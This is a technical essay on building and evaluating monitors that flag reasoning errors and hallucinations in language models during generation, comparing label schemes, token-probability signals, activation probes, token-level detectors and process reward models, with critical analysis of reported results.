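Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so many developers estimate the labels by sampling. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes how Math-Shepherd judges a step by the estimated probability of reaching the correct answer from there. The developer cuts the chain after the step and has a model finish it several times. A soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, while a hard label counts the step as correct if at least one of them does.

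This method can label a wrong step "correct". If the model recovers from the error at step 3 in 40% of continuations, the probability that at least one of eight continuations succeeds, and the step therefore passes, is 1 − 0.6⁸, or 98%. Even if the model recovers only 10% of the time, the step passes 57% of the time. As a model gets better at correcting itself, the method labels more of its errors "correct". The method can also fail a sound step when the problem is hard and all eight continuations go wrong later.

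The labels depend on which model writes the continuations. Yang and colleagues had two models label the steps of 1,000 solutions using this method, and report that the models agreed on only 79% of steps, with less agreement on longer chains. The method is also slow. Labelling almost a million steps with eight continuations each took about 23,000 hours of A100 processor time.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, repair these labels by checking how each continuation succeeded. Their method has four stages:

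1. Sample eight continuations after the step.
2. Ask a language model to examine each continuation that reaches the right answer and decide whether it did so by explicitly revising or rejecting the step.
3. If it did, count that continuation as a failure for this step.
4. Recompute the label from the revised results.

Suppose that three of the eight continuations from step 3 of the pencil problem reach 23, each after pointing out that 14 × 2 is 28. The original hard label is therefore "correct". After the check, none of the eight counts as a success, so the label becomes "wrong". Continuations from step 6 have nothing to correct, so that step keeps its label of "correct". Unlike first-error labels, the repaired labels can return to zero.

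Xie and colleagues compared both kinds of label with human labels from PRM800K. The figures below come from using a 7-billion-parameter model as the judge:

| Model writing the continuations | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 65.5% | 66.9% | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.5% | 69.3% | 0.671 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.0% | 68.2% | 0.521 | 0.685 |
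| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 61.0% | 67.8% | 0.551 | 0.687 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.1% | 66.7% | 0.549 | 0.680 |

Relabelling helped in every case, but about three labels in ten still disagreed with the human ones. This may be partly because the judge looks for explicit corrections. In the pencil problem, the model replaces 134 with 138 at step 7 without marking 134 as wrong, so step 4 could easily keep its label of "correct".

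A reward model trained on the original labels had an average F1 of 30.4 on ProcessBench, and relabelling raised it to 44.3. Xie and colleagues then ran three more rounds of training in which the reward model's own score replaced any label that differed from it by more than a set amount. This raised the F1 to 57.4. They justify the replacement by assuming that few wrong labels remain after relabelling, so a large disagreement probably means a bad label. But in the check against human labels, the combination of models they used to build the training set still got 31% of labels wrong. Although the extra rounds improved the score, they could also entrench mistakes the reward model makes consistently.

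One printed example asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The model treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime and answers 484 instead of 40. The reward model trained on the original labels scored this false step 88.9 out of 100. Relabelling lowered the score to 42.6, and the extra rounds lowered it to 35.8. Both later versions also gave low scores to the steps that built on the mistake.

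### Labelling steps and prefixes together

Lu and colleagues built their dataset for streaming detection and gave every sentence a step label and a recoverable prefix label. They took the questions from existing collections of multi-step questions and difficult reasoning tasks, and generated the chains with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B |
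|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 3,400 | 3,000 | 3,500 |
| Usable chains, approx. | 2,500 | 2,900 | 2,800 |
| Wrong final answers | 73.5% | 66.6% | 48.3% |
| Steps with an error label | 38.8% | 36.0% | 13.7% |
| Steps with a wrong-prefix label | 59.0% | 50.7% | 27.6% |

The last two rows show why both labels are necessary. In the DeepSeek chains, at least half of the steps where the prefix was wrong had no error label of their own. The share was at least 34% for Llama and at least 29% for Qwen.

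Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling. It first compared the final answer with the reference answer, ignoring differences in wording and format. Its verdict was then included in the prompt for labelling the steps. If the answer was incorrect, Claude had to find where the reasoning went wrong and make sure the last prefix label was 1. If the answer was correct, Claude had to check whether the chain had fixed any earlier errors.

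Lu and colleagues then applied two sets of rules. The terminal rule requires the last prefix label to be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and they discarded any chain that broke it. The transition rules compare each change in the prefix label with the step label at the same point:

| Change in prefix label | Step label 0 | Step label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 0 | Valid recovery | Anomalous recovery |
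| From 0 to 1 | Spurious degradation | Valid degradation |

In an anomalous recovery, the reasoning supposedly became sound at a step that was itself wrong. In a spurious degradation, it became unsound at a step with no error. Lu and colleagues discarded chains with either change only if the previous state had lasted long, typically five steps or more.

These rules catch some bad labels but miss others. If the model in the pencil problem never corrected its total and rounded 22.3 up to 23 at step 6, its answer would be right but its reasoning wrong, since 134 pencils are not enough to give 23 to each of six classes. The terminal rule requires a final label of 0 when the answer is right, so the annotator could satisfy it only by inventing a recovery at step 6. That recovery would be anomalous, but the error would have lasted only three steps, so the chain would stay in the dataset as a false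 example of self-correction. A valid recovery also needs only an error-free step, so "There are six classes" would qualify even though it corrects nothing.

People reviewed a random 5% of the chains that passed the rules, roughly 400, and agreed with the labels more than 96% of the time. They looked especially closely at numerical steps and at whether each recovery was a real correction or a lucky guess. This is good evidence that most labels are reasonable, but weaker evidence that they mark exactly where errors begin and end. If the 96% refers to steps, a Llama chain with 23 steps would have about one disputed label on average, which is enough to move an onset or a recovery.

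The golf puzzle shows how much one label can matter. Step 12 contains the false claim that two of the premises contradict each other. Lu and colleagues call this a critical error in their commentary, but the step label and prefix label are both 0, and the prefix label stays at 0 until step 24. Their monitor's score rose from 0.24 to 0.52 at step 12, just above the alarm threshold. They call this an early warning, but by their own labels it was a false alarm. The reference answer also affects the labels, and it appears to be wrong. With the right answer, the annotator would have had to label the final prefix sound, despite all the contradictions in it.

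### Hindsight and discarded chains

An annotator who reads the whole chain has information that an online monitor doesn't. This is harmless for an error like 14 × 2 = 24 in step 3, which is wrong whether or not the model later corrects it. An annotator who notices the error only on reaching step 6 can still label step 3 correctly. The extra information causes problems when a step's label depends on later steps, which aren't yet available to the monitor.

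Knowing the final answer can change how an annotator labels a step. For example, an unsupported guess about a date is doubtful but not clearly false. If the final answer is wrong, an annotator who has to find where the reasoning failed may choose this guess, but the same guess may pass as sound if the answer is right. The monitor then learns the average of the two labels, and its score drifts towards predicting whether the final answer will be right.

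A team can test for this by cutting a chain after the doubtful step, letting the model finish it ten times, and having the annotator label each complete chain separately. If the labels up to the cut change with the ending, they are partly outcome labels. A second annotator could label a sample of steps without seeing the later text or the reference answer. Where the two annotators disagree, a third reader can decide whether the later text exposed an existing error or changed the standard for judging the step.

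Abandoned errors are harder to label fairly than explicitly corrected ones. In the Descartes chain, the prefix label returns to 0 at step 22, when the model stops discussing his birthplace. The annotator knew that the model never returned to the subject, but at step 22 it still might have. A monitor can therefore reasonably wait a few more steps before lowering its score, although by these labels it would be late. An explicit correction, like the one in the pencil problem, lets the monitor lower its score immediately.

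Discarding chains causes a different problem, because a monitor in use can't skip the confusing ones. About 26% of the Llama chains, 3% of the Qwen chains and 20% of the DeepSeek chains were excluded from the usable set. The counts aren't broken down by reason, but the rules remove the kinds of chain that would be difficult to monitor, such as those that reach a right answer despite an uncorrected error.

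Lu and colleagues report that their monitor's final verdict was correct for 78% of the usable Llama chains. The figure for all 3,400 questions would be about 57% if the monitor was wrong about every discarded chain, and about 84% if it was right about every one. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is wide enough to affect a choice between monitors. A team can narrow it by having people label a sample of the discarded chains, allowing "unclear" as an answer, and reporting the monitor's results on that sample separately.

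## Choosing a signal the monitor can read during generation

Labels define what a monitor should flag, but the monitor also needs a signal that is available while the model is still writing. It can use the probabilities the model assigns to its own tokens, or a probe on the model's activations. It can also pass the text to a second model, either a detector that scores every token or a process reward model that scores every step.

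| Signal | Access needed | Extra computation | Earliest score | After a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's output probabilities | Almost none | Before the token appears | May rise, or may have fallen long before |
| Probe on activations | The model's internals | Almost none | At each token or at the end of each step | Depends on the training labels |
| Token-level detector | The text | A second model, often small | At each token, if it works on partial text | Depends on the training labels |
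| Process reward model | The text, divided into steps | A second model, often with billions of parameters | At the end of each step | Often still treats the reasoning as wrong |

"The text" includes the chain of thought, so an outside team can't use the last two signals on reasoning that the provider hides.

The computation a second model adds depends on its size. A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a 7-billion-parameter reward model about doubles the computation of a 7-billion-parameter generator but adds only a tenth to that of a 70-billion-parameter one. This assumes the reward model stores its intermediate results. If it reprocesses the whole prefix after every step, then over 32 steps of equal length it processes 528 steps' worth of text instead of 32. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, by comparison, needs about 4,000 multiplications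 per token.

### Token probabilities

Before writing a token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A monitor can use the log-probability of the token the model picks, or the entropy of the whole distribution:

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the probability of the k-th possible token. Entropy is low when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. A model that is inventing a date often has many plausible dates to choose from, so high entropy can be a sign of hallucination.

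Uncertainty in the token probabilities mostly signals a hallucination at its first token. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) recomputes these probabilities for four open models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, using RAGTruth, a collection of model answers with token-level hallucination labels. Each model had between 1,395 and 1,953 hallucinated spans, with a median length of six to eight tokens. Entropy distinguished the first token of a span from non-hallucinated tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens in a span, none of the measures tested did much better than chance.

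The later tokens are easy to predict because they follow from the first. Suppose a model wrongly says a university is in Rotterdam. Many cities are plausible before it writes "Rot", but "terdam" is almost certain afterwards. If the model adds "in the Netherlands", that is also false but predictable after "Rotterdam".

Entropy often returns to normal one token after a hallucination begins, even if the model never corrects it. A monitor that averages entropy over a whole span will therefore lose most of the signal, and one that switches off its alarm when entropy returns to normal will often do so while the error is still uncorrected. Entropy can help to find where a hallucination begins, but the monitor needs another signal to detect when the error no longer matters.

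The 0.8 figure comes from pooling tokens across all responses. Within single responses, the result for the first token varied widely, which is a problem for a monitor that has to judge one response at a time. Snel and Oh leave the last token of each span to future work, so their results don't show whether the probabilities mark the end of a hallucination.

### Probes for invented names and dates

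Obeso and colleagues trained probes to detect fabricated entities, such as names, dates and citations. An entity has a clear first and last token, and an annotator can check it by searching the web. A claim may not be complete until the end of a sentence, and fact-checking systems usually reword it, so it is hard to tell which tokens were wrong.

The prompts came from LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for detailed factual answers, and an extension about ten times as large that covers specialist topics, famous people, citations and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web and labelled each entity as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The last two labels counted as hallucinations, so a true but obscure name could be treated as fabricated.

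These labels are fairly noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of them in a sample of 50. Obeso and colleagues also inserted errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, and the labelling system found 729 of the 904 errors (81%) but wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Even a perfect probe would appear to make mistakes when scored against these labels.

The linear probe uses activations from a layer about 95% of the way through the model. A second version, the LoRA probe, also adds small matrices to the earlier layers and trains them to make hallucinations easier to detect from the activations. This also changes what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues limited this by penalising differences between the adapted model's predictions and the original's. With a moderate penalty, the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.89, and a judge model chose the adapted model's answers slightly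 more often than the original's.

An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, and the training loss partly uses the same maximum, so one high-scoring token is enough to flag the entity. Each cell in the Llama-3.3-70B results gives the AUC, then the share of hallucinations caught when the detector wrongly flags 10% of sound items.

| Test | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
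|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 / 30% | 0.71 / 39% | 0.87 / 65% | 0.90 / 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 / 24% | 0.60 / 26% | 0.87 / 65% | 0.91 / 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 / 55% | 0.81 / 55% | 0.95 / 86% | 0.98 / 95% |
| MATH (mathematical solutions) | 0.69 / 32% | 0.79 / 40% | 0.86 / 69% | 0.88 / 65% |

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies between several sampled answers, so using it during generation takes a lot of compute. The probes did better than both kinds of entropy on every test with this model, and the gap was widest on long answers.

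These probes are still too weak for many uses. At a 10% false-positive rate, an answer with 50 genuine entities would produce five false alarms on average, while the LoRA probe would miss more than a quarter of the fabricated ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried having the model stop and decline to answer whenever any token's score passed a threshold. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers, and they conclude that the method isn't ready for production.

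The MATH result is surprising because the probes had learned only from labelled entities. It suggests that the activations carry some general information about whether the model is right. But the test used the highest token score in each solution to predict whether the answer was wrong. A probe could do well by reacting to the final line, long after the error. The maximum also can't fall as the solution continues. If the wrong total at step 3 of the pencil problem scored 0.9, the whole solution would score at least 0.9, even though the model corrected the total and got the right answer. So the result doesn't show that these probes can locate reasoning errors or register corrections.

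The probes can also miss false statements that contain no fabricated entity, such as the many that assert a wrong relationship between real people, places or dates. The training data also has to resemble the text the probe will monitor. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower in AUC on long text than probes trained on long text, while training on long text lowered AUC on short answers by less than 0.05.

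A probe trained on one model's activations can score text written by another model. Across five models, AUCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model results. A team that has the text but not the activations could run an open model over the text and apply a probe to the open model's activations, though it would have to pay to run a second model. Every probe did worse on text from larger models, so a small open model may be a poor monitor for a much stronger one.

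A more complex probe may help a little. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, trained a small neural network on the same kind of data, using Qwen2.5-7B. On LongFact, it caught 70.2% of hallucinations at a 10% false-positive rate, compared with 68.9% for a linear probe. The AUC rose more, from 0.902 to 0.953, but the table gives the same values for accuracy, a different measure, so at least one of the columns is probably wrong.

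### Probes for reasoning steps

A reasoning error may involve a whole sentence, so a step-level probe has to combine the activations of many tokens into one vector. The obvious method is to average over every token written so far. Lu and colleagues show why this makes new errors hard to detect. If step i has L_i tokens, the current step t makes up only this share of the average:

L_t / (L_1 + L_2 + … + L_t)

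If the steps are equally long, the third step contributes a third of the average when it is added, and the thirtieth contributes only a thirtieth. An error or a correction at step 30 therefore barely changes the result.

Averaging within a single step has a similar problem. Each token's activation builds on those before it, so Lu and colleagues treat it as the sum of the changes made by every token up to that point. The first change is then part of every activation in the step, while the last is part of only one. In an average over L tokens, the k-th change has the weight

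1 − (k − 1)/L

In a step of 20 tokens, the first change has a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 1/20. This weighting is a problem when the error comes at the end of the step, as in "That is 140 plus 24, which makes 164."

Their solution is to use only the current step and give later tokens more weight. Token j in a step of L tokens gets a weight proportional to

exp((j − 1)/(L − 1))

so the last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first. The probe doesn't lose the earlier context, because the activations in the current step already depend on it. These are the AUCs, in percent, for detecting steps with an error label:

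| Input to the probe | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prefix | 82.3 | 81.0 | 90.4 |
| Current step, later tokens weighted more | 87.8 | 86.7 | 93.3 |

Most of the gain seems to come from ignoring earlier steps. On Llama, using only the last token of the current step gave 85.5%, and taking the maximum of each activation across the step gave 86.2%. Weighting later tokens more heavily adds perhaps one or two points over these simpler methods. The choice of layer matters about as much, since AUC on Llama rose from 82.7% at layer 2 to 88.0% at layer 16.

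Lu and colleagues also tested a probe that replaced activations with 32 statistics of the token probabilities in each step, such as the mean, the minimum and the largest drop between neighbouring tokens. Its AUC was 74.7% on the same Llama steps, 13 points below that of the best activation probe. This is a strong reason for a team with access to the model's internals to use them.

### Missing early errors

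The probes detect errors much better late in a chain than early, a difference that the overall AUC doesn't show. When Lu and colleagues divided the Llama chains into thirds and used an alarm threshold of 0.5 throughout, the probes caught 31% to 34% of errors in the first third and over 80% in the last. The early misses matter most because intervening early would save the most computation and prevent the most follow-on errors.

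Lu and colleagues attribute this partly to weaker evidence in early steps and partly to the smaller number of errors there. The second explanation probably matters more, because the AUC falls along the chain, from about 0.89 to 0.82. The probe is better at ranking errors above sound steps early in the chain, but too few early errors score above 0.5. The published accuracy figures imply that around a tenth of early steps contained an error, compared with more than half of late steps. A probe trained on such data learns to give early steps low scores. A lower threshold for early steps should therefore catch more of their errors, but it would also raise more false alarms.

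The high recall at the end may also be less useful than it looks, because the step labels sometimes mark steps that only build on an earlier error, as in the chain about Descartes. Some of the late "errors" that the probe catches may follow from mistakes made much earlier. A team that wants to intervene early should measure recall on the first error in each chain separately from recall on later errors.

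One of the early figures also seems to be wrong. Lu and colleagues report a precision of about 0.75 throughout the chain and an F1 below 0.35 in the first third, but a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.31 to 0.34 would give an F1 of about 0.45. Precision in early steps may be lower than they report, in which case lowering the threshold there would cause more false alarms than their figure implies.

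### Process reward models compared with token probabilities

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares two signals using the same monitors. The generator was Mistral-7B-Instruct, which solved only 26% of the problems from the MATH dataset. One signal was the score that a process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, gave each step. The other was the generator's lowest token log-probability in the step, which needs no second model.

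The researchers calibrated each monitor to limit the share of correct solutions it flagged. With that limit near 30%, the reward model caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, and the log-probability of the chosen token caught about half. Out of 100 solutions, 26 would be correct, and either monitor might flag up to eight of them. Of the 74 wrong solutions, the reward model would catch at least 66, the log-probability about 37, and random alarms at the same rate about 22. Measures based on the full probability distribution did no better than the log-probability.

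This is good evidence that a reward model is worth the extra compute in mathematics, where developers have trained good ones, but it doesn't show that the same is true for legal or medical text. Schirmer and colleagues also didn't test a probe on activations, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a probe could match the reward model with a fraction of the compute.

The experiment also provides little evidence about self-correction. The labels depend only on the final answer, and an alarm stays on once raised, so an alarm on a real error counts as false if the model later fixes the error. Mistral-7B is an older model without special training for long reasoning, so its solutions probably contain few corrections.

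### A separate detector for every token

Process reward models need text that divides neatly into steps. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement with TokenHD, a family of detectors that score each token of ordinary text. The detectors are built from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

Four language models created the training labels by marking incorrect passages in mathematical solutions by GPT-4o-mini. Only 64% of their quotations matched the original text exactly. One of the four, o4-mini, then searched for the intended wording, which raised the share to 98%. Min and colleagues combined the four sets of labels, giving more weight to the more reliable models, and trained on about 49,000 solutions. GPT-5 and o3 labelled the test solutions.

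On Math-500, a standard problem set, the smallest detector had a token-level F1 of 63.6 on flawed solutions and the largest 64.6. They differed more on sound solutions, where the smallest left 94.8% of tokens unflagged and the largest 98.7%. In a sound solution of 400 tokens, that means about 21 wrongly flagged tokens for the smallest detector and five for the largest. An online monitor that raises an alarm at a single flagged token could therefore interrupt many sound solutions, even with the largest detector, unless the wrongly flagged tokens are concentrated in a few of them.

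TokenHD also scored far higher than a process reward model with 72 billion parameters, which had an F1 of 34.6 on Math-500. Much of the gap may reflect the difference between marking steps and marking tokens, rather than a weakness at finding errors, because Min and colleagues gave every token in a step the reward model's score for that step. If an error takes up five tokens of a 40-token step, a reward model that identifies the step perfectly would flag all 40, for a precision of 12.5% and an F1 of 22.

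For some purposes, the exact position of an error doesn't matter much. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini its own wrong solutions and let it try again up to three times. It corrected 16.9% when told only that the answer was wrong, 19.1% when TokenHD's scores marked the suspect paragraphs and 19.9% when they marked the suspect tokens. Marking the true errors raised the rate only to 20.3%.

The detector works less well on unfamiliar text. The largest version, trained only on mathematics, had F1 scores of 49.4 and 41.3 on two sets of programming solutions by GPT-4o-mini. Adding code to the training data raised these to 73.6 and 70.2. Its F1 on mathematics fell from 64.6 to 41.4 when the solutions came from Gemini 2.0 Flash instead of GPT-4o-mini, and extra training on Gemini's solutions and on code barely improved it.

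Min and colleagues present TokenHD as a tool for checking finished responses and don't test it on partial ones. Qwen3 models process text from left to right, so a version of TokenHD that keeps this design could score tokens as they arrive. A team would still need to measure its detection delay before relying on it as an online monitor.

### Errors, hesitation and corrections

A monitor for reasoning models has to tell apart sentences that share most of their words. At step 3 of the pencil problem, the model might write any of these:

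- **Error:** "14 × 2 is 24."
- **Hesitation:** "Is 14 × 2 really 24? I should check."
- **Correction:** "14 × 2 is 28, not 24."

Among errors, hesitations and corrections, only errors are false claims. None of the studies of these signals compares their scores on all three, so the evidence is indirect.

Token probabilities are the signal most likely to make a monitor confuse hesitation, error and correction. When a model hesitates between several plausible continuations, entropy rises even though the model has said nothing false. A correction departs from the preceding text, so it may also contain improbable tokens. In *PHRBench*, sharp shifts in next-token predictions were much more common in successful corrections than in other responses. A monitor that treats high entropy or improbable tokens as signs of error might therefore flag the correction, and it could miss the original mistake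 if the model made it confidently.

The evidence for step-level probes is somewhat better. In one reasoning chain from Lu and colleagues, the step score rises at an error and falls soon after the correction, while their prefix score takes several more steps to fall. But in another chain, the step score sometimes falls even though the attempted correction has failed. A low step score means only that the current step looks sound, and the reasoning may still rest on an earlier error.

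The same applies to TokenHD. In their annotation guidelines, Min and colleagues tell human reviewers to mark the original error but not later steps that inherit it. A detector that follows this rule would flag the wrong total at step 3 of the pencil problem and give a low score at step 4, two steps before the correction. It might also flag the "24" in "not 24", because that repeats the wrong number.

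The three process reward models that Yang and colleagues tested accepted fewer self-corrected solutions than error-free ones. This could mean that the models gave the corrections low scores, or that they correctly gave the original errors low scores and the later corrections could not offset them. Distinguishing these explanations requires the scores at each step, not just whether the whole solution was accepted.

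A direct test would be easy to run. A team could write a few hundred sets of sentences like the three above, insert each sentence after the same prefix and compare the scores. Each set should include a false correction, such as "Wait, let me check. 14 × 2 is 24, so that was right." If the score falls as much after this sentence as after a real correction, the signal is responding to the language of checking and not to whether the model has fixed the error.

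## Training a monitor whose score can rise and fall

A monitor must score both the prefix and the current step to follow reasoning through an error and its correction. Ideally, the prefix score would match the recoverable prefix labels, staying high through steps 4 and 5 of the pencil problem and falling at step 6. How closely the trained monitor's score matches these labels depends partly on its loss, which training reduces by adjusting the monitor's weights.

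### Learning from the prefix labels

Lu and colleagues train one probe for steps and another for prefixes. The prefix probe receives the step probe's score and a single vector that combines the current step's activations. It does not store its own earlier scores, so when it scores step 5, its only information about step 3 comes from the activations at step 5, which depend on the earlier text.

The first part of the loss is cross-entropy, which compares each prefix score c with its label. It costs −log c when the label is 1 and −log(1 − c) when the label is 0, so a prefix score of 0.8 costs 0.22 while the error stands and 1.61 once the model has corrected it. The *anchor loss* averages these costs over the T steps of a chain and gives the last step extra weight:

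anchor loss = (1/T) Σ w_t × cross-entropy(y_t, c_t), where w_T = λ_final and every other w_t = 1

Lu and colleagues don't report the value they used for λ_final. If it were 5, the last step would carry 42% of the total weight in an eight-step chain and 14% in a 32-step one.

They add the weight so that the score is right at the end of a long chain. But their rules label the last prefix by whether the final answer is right, so the added weight trains the probe more heavily on the outcome. The same probe scores every step, so this also affects how it scores step 3. With a large enough λ_final, the monitor would drift towards predicting whether the answer is right and inherit the faults of outcome labels.

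### Speeding up the alarm

The second part of the loss, the *synchronisation loss*, applies when the prefix score is lower than the step score s:

synchronisation loss = Σ max(0, s_t − c_t)² × s_t²

The total loss is the anchor loss plus λ_sync times this sum. Some examples for a single step:

| Step score | Prefix score | Shortfall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.014 |
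| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the step probe has detected an error but the prefix score is lagging, so the penalty is high. In the second row, the step probe signals an error only weakly. Multiplying by the squared step score makes the penalty about 20 times smaller, which keeps a noisy step probe from raising the prefix score.

The third row could be step 4, where the error persists, or step 6, where the model has just corrected it. The synchronisation loss is zero in both cases. It speeds up alarms, but only the anchor loss trains recovery.

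The synchronisation loss can even keep the prefix score high after a correction if the step probe is wrong. Suppose the probe mistakes the correction "14 × 2 is 28, not 24" for an error and scores it 0.9. The prefix label is 0, so the anchor loss pushes the prefix score towards 0 while the synchronisation loss pushes it towards 0.9. The result depends on chain length, because the published formulas average the anchor loss over the steps but sum the synchronisation loss. If λ_sync is 1 and the chain has 20 steps, the total loss for this step is lowest at a prefix score of 0.77. If both losses were averaged, it would be lowest at 0.16. Lu and colleagues don't report λ_sync, and a smaller value would reduce the problem. I recommend averaging both losses so that the step probe's mistakes don't count for more in longer chains.

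### Adding a term that lowers the score

The obvious remedy for slow recovery is a mirror image of the synchronisation loss, which would penalise a prefix score that is higher than the step score:

max(0, c_t − s_t)² × (1 − s_t)²

The penalty for the third row of the table would then be 0.40 instead of zero. This would help lower the prefix score at step 6. But steps 4 and 5 also combine a low step score with a high prefix score, and there the prefix score is correct. Such steps are common in the chains that Lu and colleagues labelled. On all of them, the new term would push the prefix score away from its label, and the prefix score would tend to become a copy of the step score.

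A safer version would apply the penalty only where the prefix label has returned to 0, which is possible because the labels are available during training. Steps 4 and 5 would incur no extra penalty, while a score that stayed high after step 6 would be penalised more than it is now. Fewer alarms would then stay on when the reasoning is sound.

Giving recoveries extra weight is risky because they are harder to label than errors. Some labelled recoveries may be lucky guesses, and a probe can learn to react to the word "wait" instead of the correction that follows it. The extra weight would strengthen both mistakes, and the monitor would then clear its alarm while the error was still there. Training would need plenty of failed corrections with a prefix label of 1, like those in the runners example. Lu and colleagues didn't try either version.

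### How well the prefix score predicts the answer

At the last step, the prefix score is a verdict on the whole chain. Lu and colleagues compared their verdicts with those of three other probes trained on the same labels. ICR Probe tracks how the model's internal states shift during the reasoning, LLM-Check measures how spread out those states are, and the third probe uses the average activation over the whole prefix. Each cell gives the AUC followed by the accuracy, in percent. The bottom row, which is not from their comparison, shows the accuracy of giving every chain the more common verdict, based on the share of wrong final answers in the dataset.

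| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICR Probe | 57.4 / 74.1 | 55.9 / 65.4 | 85.6 / 77.4 |
| LLM-Check | 56.9 / 77.3 | 65.1 / 69.3 | 66.1 / 56.5 |
| Average over the whole prefix | 61.1 / 77.7 | 78.7 / 71.3 | 91.3 / 87.4 |
| Prefix probe with both losses | 72.7 / 78.0 | 81.1 / 76.1 | 92.2 / 87.5 |
| Same verdict for every chain | 50.0 / 73.5 | 50.0 / 66.6 | 50.0 / 51.7 |

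Going by the bottom row, calling every Llama chain wrong would be right about 73.5% of the time, so the monitor's 78.0% accuracy is only four to five points better. The monitor adds more than nine points on Qwen and about 36 on DeepSeek. These margins are approximate because the test chains may contain a different share of wrong answers from the full dataset.

AUC is a better guide because it doesn't depend on that share. With an AUC of 72.7% on Llama, the monitor is useful but far from reliable. It does best on the DeepSeek model, the only one of the three trained on a reasoning model's output.

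Across all steps, the prefix probe barely differs from the prefix average, with AUCs of 87.3%, 88.0% and 88.0% against 86.7%, 86.7% and 87.3%. The gap is wider at the last step on Llama, where the prefix average drops to 61.1%. One likely reason is that wrong prefixes become more common as a Llama chain goes on, making up 59% of all steps but about 73% of last steps. A monitor can therefore do fairly well across all steps by giving later steps higher scores, but this helps little when the test includes only last steps.

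Lu and colleagues credit the improvement to the step score, but their experiments don't isolate its effect. Their probe differs from the prefix average in its input, its access to the step score, the extra weight on the last step and the synchronisation loss. Any of these could explain the 11.6-point gain on Llama. The extra weight is a strong candidate, since it trains the probe for the verdict that this test measures. Retraining the probe with each change removed in turn would show which ones matter, and training such probes takes little compute.

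### Why the score falls slowly

Lu and colleagues found that the prefix score rises quickly after an error but falls only after several sound steps in a row, as in the Descartes chain. This slowness can help when an attempted correction fails, because the prefix score rightly stays high even if the step score dips. The prefix score also stays low when the step score has small spikes during a sound chain.

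One stated aim is a prefix score that changes smoothly unless the evidence is strong, but neither loss rewards smoothness. The labels switch from 1 to 0 in a single step, so the anchor loss is lowest when the score does too. Something other than the losses must therefore cause the score to fall slowly.

The one-way synchronisation loss and the data may both contribute. Every recovery follows an onset, but a chain that ends with a wrong answer has one onset with no recovery after it. If 73.5% of the roughly 2,500 usable Llama chains ended that way, the data contained about 1,800 more onsets than recoveries. A sound step is also weaker evidence of a recovery than a false statement is of an onset, because models often reason validly from a wrong number. A monitor should therefore lower its score slowly after ordinary sound steps and quickly after an explicit correction, which requires some way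 to tell the two apart.

### Separate chances of breaking and repairing

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a process reward model, built on Qwen3-4B, that estimates two probabilities for each step and uses them in its score. The break probability α is the chance that the step introduces an unresolved error if the reasoning was sound before it. The repair probability β is the chance that the step resolves or replaces an earlier error if there was one. The model estimates both by comparing its internal state at a pair of marker tokens before the step with its state at a matching pair after it, so the method can work on partial text.

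Let e_t be the probability that the reasoning contains an unresolved error after step t, starting from e_0 = 0. Then

e_t = (1 − e_{t−1}) α_t + e_{t−1} (1 − β_t)

The first part covers new errors and the second covers old ones that the step leaves in place. (Gan and colleagues use 1 − e_t as the reward.) With invented probabilities, the pencil problem looks like this:

| Step | Break α | Repair β | Error score e |
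|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 3 (error) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| 6 (correction) | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The score stays high through steps 4 and 5, even though those steps look sound, because the formula carries the earlier score forward. The score then falls in a single step when the model corrects the total.

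In the table, the score also falls slightly at steps 4 and 5, even though the model has repaired nothing. If the model never corrected its total and wrote 20 more ordinary steps with the same probabilities, the score would fall from 0.90 to about 0.43, and an alarm threshold of 0.5 would no longer catch the error. A repair probability of 0.05 on an ordinary step is therefore too high for long chains.

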